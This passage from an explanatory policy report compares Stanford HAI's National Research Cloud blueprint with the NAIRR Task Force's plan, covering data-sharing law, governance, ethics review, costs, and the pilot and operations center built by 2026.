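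Avoiding agency status might not have helped anyway, because the Act's definition of an agency that receives records for matching includes the agency's contractors, and the blueprint's preferred alternative was a centre run by a contractor. But the blueprint correctly predicted trouble from cautious officials. Ortiz reports that government auditors found agencies interpreting the scope of the matching rules differently, partly because of unclear guidance.

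The Act's restriction on disclosure is a bigger obstacle because it applies whatever form the NRC takes. An agency can't disclose a person's record without that person's written consent unless an exception applies. One exception is for "routine use", a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record, and the agency has to announce such uses in advance. Ho and colleagues thought this exception might cover some research, but that the question needed further study.

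The Blueprint relied mainly on the Privacy Act's exception for statistical research. This lets an agency give records to someone who promises in writing to use them only for statistical research or reporting, provided the records are "in a form that is not individually identifiable". The Act doesn't define statistical research, but a later law defines a statistical purpose as describing, estimating or analysing the characteristics of groups without identifying their members.

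Some AI research fits that definition well, such as training a model on thousands of patients' records to learn which treatments work, because it studies a group. The definition does not cover an agency's use of that model to decide whether one veteran receives a benefit. Research to develop a tool for making such decisions later is harder to classify. The blueprint's summary says confidently that most AI research would qualify, but the privacy chapter says only that the exception may cover "at least some forms" of it. The chapter's caution seems more justified. The blueprint also predicted that agencies would favour projects that served their own purposes, which could exclude much of the basic research that the NRC was supposed to support.

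The exception is also hard to reconcile with the safe rooms, which were supposed to give researchers access to raw records, because agencies would have had to make records non-identifiable before handing them over. Removing names might not be enough, since a rare disease and a home town can together identify a patient. The Department of Veterans Affairs would have had to remove more detail or find another legal basis for sharing its records. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that Congress could remove many of the obstacles, for example by exempting the NRC from the limits on linking data or by making it liable for breaches in place of the agencies.

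### Who would run it

For the short term, Ho and colleagues recommended a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which an agency sponsors and an outside contractor runs. FFRDCs often get closer access to their sponsor's data than ordinary contractors do, and they can recruit skilled people more easily than the government can. Nick Hart and Nancy Potok had recommended an FFRDC in 2020 for the National Secure Data Service, a proposed federal service for linking government data and giving researchers access to it.

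The Blueprint acknowledged several weaknesses in using a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC). An FFRDC has to do research closely tied to its sponsor's work, and other agencies might not cooperate with the sponsor. Several agencies could sponsor one centre together, or each could have its own, but separate centres would need separate arrangements for computing. FFRDCs also had a history of cost overruns and ageing facilities. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, more than half of the equipment was at least 50 years old.

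For the long term, the Blueprint favoured a public-private partnership governed by federal officials, academics and technology companies. This would put data and computing under one organisation, which would matter more once the NRC had its own machines and data from many agencies. One of the Blueprint's examples was a Canadian partnership that distributes Alberta's map data and claims to have saved its users $6.8 million. Map data is much less sensitive than medical records, though, and the Blueprint acknowledged that the evidence on such partnerships was mixed. The partners might also disagree about contracts, security and intellectual property. The plan would also give technology companies a say in running a service that was meant to make research less dependent on them.

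A new agency would have had its own staff and mission, and Congress could have given it the power to demand data. Ho and colleagues rejected this option partly because of the Privacy Act, but their practical objections were stronger. The agency would begin with no data of its own and would struggle to hire people at government salaries. It would have to build a huge computing facility while solving the problem of data access, and a new administration might interfere with its research. They accepted that ambitious legislation could make an agency viable. An FFRDC would also lack the power to demand data, so the choice was between an FFRDC that could start quickly and an agency that might eventually have more authority.

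### Ethics and intellectual property

University review boards examine research on human subjects, but they often don't examine AI projects that use existing data. Ho and colleagues still opposed an ethics review of every project before it began, because there would be too many proposals and projects change as they develop. Reviewers would also have only vague standards to apply, so officials might block research for political reasons. In the interview with Stanford HAI, for example, King asks whether people would want a political appointee deciding who may study a contested topic.

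The Blueprint proposed requiring an ethics impact statement from researchers who wanted restricted data or more than the base level of computing power. Those applications would be reviewed anyway, so the statement would add little work. For other researchers, the National Research Cloud would investigate complaints afterwards and could withdraw access for clear and serious violations.

This protects academic freedom fairly well, but the amount of computing power is a crude measure of risk. A researcher could build a harmful tool with public data and a small allotment, and complaints would help only if someone noticed. Political interference also remains a threat because federal agencies could file complaints. King says an independent panel should decide them, while the blueprint calls for input from the NRC's leaders and lawyers, with ethics staff protected from political pressure.

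The Blueprint recommended handling intellectual property under the usual terms of federal grants, which let researchers keep their patents and copyrights while the government keeps certain rights to use the work. It also suggested that the NRC consider requiring researchers to share their results openly.

### Where the rules and the data service stand in 2026

The Privacy Act still governs the disclosure of federal records about individuals. FedRAMP began as an executive policy but has had a basis in statute since December 2022. The National Secure Data Service has made some progress but is not yet permanent. *Towards a National Secure Data Service* (Madray, 2024) explains that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 called for a five-year demonstration to test how a full service might work.

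The National Secure Data Service was still a demonstration in spring 2026, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which manages it within the NSF. NCSES's *Demonstration Projects* reports nearly 40 projects. One of them, described in America's DataHub Consortium's *Project Awards*, compares two ways of making a synthetic version of a restricted business survey. The lessons are meant to support tiered access in a future service, much as Ho and colleagues had envisaged.

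Researchers can also apply through a single portal for restricted data from all the recognised federal statistical agencies, and NSF planned in its 2026 budget request to add more datasets and features. The newsletter for this common application process, the SAP, gave 15 June 2026 as the completion date for a move to a new system. But agencies can still stop taking part, and NCSES's *SAP Annual Report 2025* lists "agency pauses" among the year's challenges. The portal is the closest thing to the single point of entry that the blueprint proposed, but the Department of Veterans Affairs is not one of the agencies it serves.

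## Which proposals did the task force adopt, and what was built?

The task force first met in July 2021, ten weeks before the blueprint came out. Over the next 18 months its 12 members held 11 public meetings, heard from 65 experts and asked the public for comments twice. The first request drew 84 responses. The second followed an interim report in May 2022 and drew 24. A public listening session that June was scheduled for two hours, but only eight people spoke and it ended after 55 minutes.

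In its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the task force concluded that a NAIRR was feasible and advisable. It put the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years.

### What the money would buy

Most of the budget, $2.25 billion, would go to resource providers, which are the universities, laboratories and companies that would supply computers, data and training. Another $370 million would pay for the Operating Entity, the independent organisation that would run the NAIRR day to day, and $30 million would pay for outside evaluation. Agencies would choose new providers every two years, spending $750 million each time. Each provider would serve for six years, so about a third of the equipment would always be fairly new.

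Unlike Ho and colleagues, the task force specified how much computing power each researcher would get. At full capacity, 150,000 researchers and students could each have 1,000 hours on a machine with four GPUs. That is more than twice what each full-time faculty member would get from an equal share of Summit, the supercomputer in the blueprint's cost estimates. Alternatively, the NAIRR could serve 75,000 people and up to 120 teams a year working on problems the size of GPT-3, with each team using as much computing as 625 ordinary users. The task force wanted the NAIRR to support both kinds of work but left the balance to whoever ran the service.

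The $2.25 billion budget looks small for 150,000 users. The NAIRR Task Force based it on one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021. Meeting demand in that period would have cost more than $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or roughly $53,000 each. At that rate, the budget would cover only about 42,000 people. The same amount of GPU computing gets cheaper over time, which may explain some of the difference, but the task force states that it made no allowance for falling prices. It also assumed that a typical NAIRR user would need about as much computing as existing users did.

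### The two plans compared

The table compares the blueprint's main proposals with the final report.

| Blueprint's proposal | Task force's plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and government data in one service | Data kept beside the computers where possible, though confidential data could stay elsewhere | Adopted |
| Tiered access to data | An open zone and a secure zone, with room for more tiers | Adopted |
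| The Five Safes | The same framework | Adopted |
| Merit competition for large requests | Quarterly peer review, plus a separate route through agencies' own grants | Adopted |
| Rent from cloud companies at once and pilot a public machine | Cloud services and public machines together, including at least one very large supercomputer | Altered |
| Base-level access for every PI without competitive review | Small allotments, worth about $1,000, after a short application | Altered |
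| An FFRDC at first, then a public-private partnership | NSF as administrative home, an interagency Steering Committee and an independent Operating Entity | Altered |
| Ethics statements for restricted data or extra computing, and complaints afterwards | An Ethics Advisory Board to help set criteria for proposals, and yearly training for all users | Altered |
| Subsidised computing for agencies that supply data | Agencies that contribute resources might get more computing to award | Altered |
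| PIs at universities first, and no businesses | Also students, nonprofits, government researchers and small businesses with federal research grants | Not adopted |
| No hosting of private datasets for others to use | A "data commons" where users share and improve data, code and models | Not adopted |

Both plans also proposed a pilot, but for different purposes. Ho and colleagues wanted to test whether a publicly owned system could be as easy to use as a commercial cloud. The task force's pilot was meant to get existing computers, software and datasets to researchers quickly while the government set up the permanent NAIRR. In that respect, it was closer to the blueprint's plan to buy cloud credits immediately.

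The task force's change to base-level access would have put many more academics through peer review, because the blueprint's base level was supposed to satisfy most of them. Staff would answer small requests within two weeks, but $1,000 was meant to be about enough for one class for a semester. A researcher who wanted the 1,000 hours in the capacity estimate would probably need a full proposal, with an estimate of the computing required and details of other funding. Requiring full proposals favours universities with staff to help write them.

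Stanford's Blueprint and the NAIRR Task Force both opposed having a single agency run the service, but for different reasons. The task force's interim report warned that an agency would favour researchers in its own field and that federal purchasing was slow, while the Blueprint based its argument partly on the Privacy Act. The interim report also listed an FFRDC among several possible operators, and the final report still allowed one to take part in a consortium.

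A majority of the members chose NSF as the administrative home. NSF would fund and supervise the Operating Entity, while senior officials from several agencies set the strategy through the Steering Committee. The interim report had also proposed a board of governors, but the members later dropped it because two supervising bodies might give the operator conflicting orders. This structure addressed a risk described in the blueprint, that other agencies might not cooperate with the sponsor of an FFRDC. But it also made the NAIRR depend on Congress funding several agencies every year for machines they would have to share.

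The task force was more cautious about government data. Researchers who wanted restricted records would still go through each agency's existing approval process. For statistical data, they would use the common application portal that Congress had required, and the National Secure Data Service might later help link records. The secure zone would be able to hold health records and other legally protected information, but the task force expected to open with public data only, because the legal work on sensitive data would take longer. Starting with public data was close to the blueprint's advice to begin with low- to moderate-risk data, but the plan did little about the agencies' reluctance to share.

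### Did the task force take these ideas from Stanford?

The NAIRR Task Force cited the blueprint once in its interim report and never in its final report. The citation supported a statement that some kinds of AI research had become so expensive that only the largest companies could take part. None of the recommendations cites the blueprint, but this is only weak evidence against influence, because committees can borrow ideas without citing the source.

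The final report's lists of briefers and consulted experts include some of the blueprint's critics but none of its four principal authors. danah boyd, the founder of Data & Society, spoke to the members in December 2021, and they also consulted Kate Crawford of the AI Now Institute. The two institutes had urged the task force to recommend against shared computing altogether, but it didn't follow that advice.

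Stanford had other ways to reach the task force. Li was a member, and Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist, briefed the members in April 2022 on reviewing AI research responsibly. HAI also answered both requests for comment. The first closed on 1 October 2021, and Route Fifty's *Driving AI innovation through a National Research Cloud* (2021) dates the blueprint's release to 6 October, so the task force may have received it before the public did. Either way, the members had it for more than seven months before publishing their interim report.

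The task force could have reached many of the same conclusions without Stanford's blueprint. The law that created the task force already called for computing located with datasets, user support, access controls and a portal, so agreement on those features is weak evidence of Stanford's influence.

Other features came from programmes that both groups knew. The task force's small "startup" allocations and quarterly review panels closely resemble those at XSEDE, the NSF-funded supercomputing network that Ho and colleagues had also studied. Several task force members knew such programmes first-hand. Dan Stanzione ran the supercomputing centre at the University of Texas at Austin, and Manish Parashar, a co-chair, headed the NSF's advanced computing office. The final report names CloudBank, the blueprint's model for buying cloud credits, as a service the NAIRR could build on.

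The Five Safes can be traced even more clearly to sources other than the blueprint. In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force credits the framework to the UK Data Service, the Coleridge Initiative and other sources, including a 2014 book on privacy and data that Julia Lane co-edited. Lane, a task force member, had co-founded the Coleridge Initiative, whose data platform was the blueprint's model for data stewards. The task force also consulted Nick Hart and Nancy Potok, whose proposal for a National Secure Data Service had shaped the blueprint's case for an FFRDC. The two plans' data proposals are therefore similar largely because they drew on the same people.

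The task force did not adopt the proposals most particular to the blueprint: automatic access for every PI, a service closed to businesses, and a move from an FFRDC to a public-private partnership. If the blueprint had been the main source for the final report, the task force would probably have adopted at least one of these intact. The blueprint may still have helped in ways that are hard to trace, by collecting the options in one place or by giving members more evidence for ideas they already favoured.

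### What HAI asked for in 2022

HAI's response to the interim report allows a more direct test, because HAI used it to make specific requests six months before the final report. In *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations of the National Artificial Intelligence*, Ho, King and colleagues (2022) wrote that a large majority of the task force's proposals "aligned very closely" with the blueprint. They singled out the independent operator, tiered access, the use of existing federal data-sharing efforts and the plan to reserve resources for trustworthy AI research. These similarities are real, but HAI had an interest in pointing them out, and similarity alone doesn't show where the ideas came from.

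In their response, Ho and colleagues first asked the task force to admit only researchers at universities and colleges for the first three years. They repeated the blueprint's arguments, including the large number of small businesses. But the interim report had proposed admitting only small businesses with federal research grants, and by HAI's own figures the two main grant programmes made only 5,000 to 7,000 awards a year. Their objection to admitting other companies doing research "in the public interest" was stronger, since someone would have to decide what qualified. The task force kept both groups of companies, but it limited the second and told the operator to give academics priority.

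HAI also asked again for base-level access by default, adding that early projects might have little to review. The interim report had required all users of the computers to pass a proposal evaluation, with a rapid review for small requests. For those requests, the final report specified a simple form, an eligibility check and an answer within two weeks. It also let users download some data and models without using any of their allotment. These changes partly met HAI's request, but XSEDE had worked in much the same way for years.

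HAI also asked for investment in both commercial cloud services and publicly owned machines. The final report provided for both, but the task force already intended to do so when HAI asked, as its interim report shows.

On ethics, Ho and colleagues again recommended impact statements and a complaints process, as the blueprint had. The final report gave the Ethics Advisory Board a role in handling complaints and applied closer review to larger requests, but it didn't adopt impact statements. Instead, the operator and the board would develop criteria for judging research proposals on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the Steering Committee would review the criteria. That gave officials more influence over which research was acceptable than the blueprint had proposed.

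The task force adopted parts of what HAI proposed, mostly where it was already leaning that way. It barely changed its position on eligibility, where the two clearly disagreed.

### From the plan to the pilot

The task force had no power to carry out its plan. It drafted a law that would have authorised $440 million a year for six years, and HAI's staff campaigned for Congress to act. In *ChatGPT shows the US government needs to step up on AI*, Wald and King used the sudden popularity of chatbots to argue for a larger government role. In the summer of 2023, members of both chambers introduced the CREATE AI Act, which followed the task force's structure and would have put the NAIRR into law. Wald argued on Stanford HAI's website that the country's future in AI depended on passing it.

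Congress didn't pass the bill before its session ended in January 2025. House members reintroduced it that March, but it was still not law when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025.

President Biden ordered a NAIRR pilot in October 2023, and NSF opened it in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and other partners. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. The government offered time on its own machines, including the Summit supercomputer. The pilot followed the task force rather than the blueprint in requiring researchers to apply with a proposal and in making small businesses with federal grants eligible.

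The donations made a fast start possible, but they let companies decide what computing to offer and when to stop, terms the government could have set if it had bought the computing. Donated credits ease the critics' worry that public money would strengthen the cloud companies, though researchers still learn to work with the donors' products.

The full NAIRR remained a plan. In May 2024, four months after the pilot opened, NSF held a workshop in Virginia for specialists in AI and research computing. Jha and Gil (2024) write in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* that the workshop was meant to identify early challenges and help plan the "envisioned" resource.

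The programme also continued after a change of president. The Trump administration's Action Plan called for a "lean and sustainable" organisation to operate the NAIRR, a more modest aim than the task force's. A $100 million programme of regional hubs followed in August 2026. An operations center under the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin was announced in September.

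The operations center is the closest equivalent so far to the task force's Operating Entity. It is a consortium of universities, a form the task force had suggested, rather than the FFRDC that Ho and colleagues preferred. Both universities had a member on the task force, Stanzione from Austin and Michael Norman from San Diego. San Diego also led CloudBank. Institutions that already ran national computing services therefore ended up running the new one, which fits the view that NSF's existing programmes shaped the NAIRR more than any outside proposal did.

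The funding is far below what the task force wanted. The $100 million for hubs is about 4% of the planned $2.6 billion, and would have covered less than three months of that budget. Pledges from Nvidia and Microsoft bring the total to $150 million, or about 6%. This total leaves out the staff and time on existing machines that agencies contributed, as well as resources from other partners. But time on existing machines mostly moves computing from one group of researchers to another. The task force had asked for $750 million of new investment every two years because it thought the existing supply was too small.

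Access to restricted government data has expanded even less. The pilot included a secure branch, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department, for research that needs privacy protections. The 2025 Action Plan called for secure computing environments at NSF and the Energy Department where researchers could use restricted federal data. But the National Secure Data Service was still a demonstration in spring 2026, and veterans' health records remained outside the common application portal.
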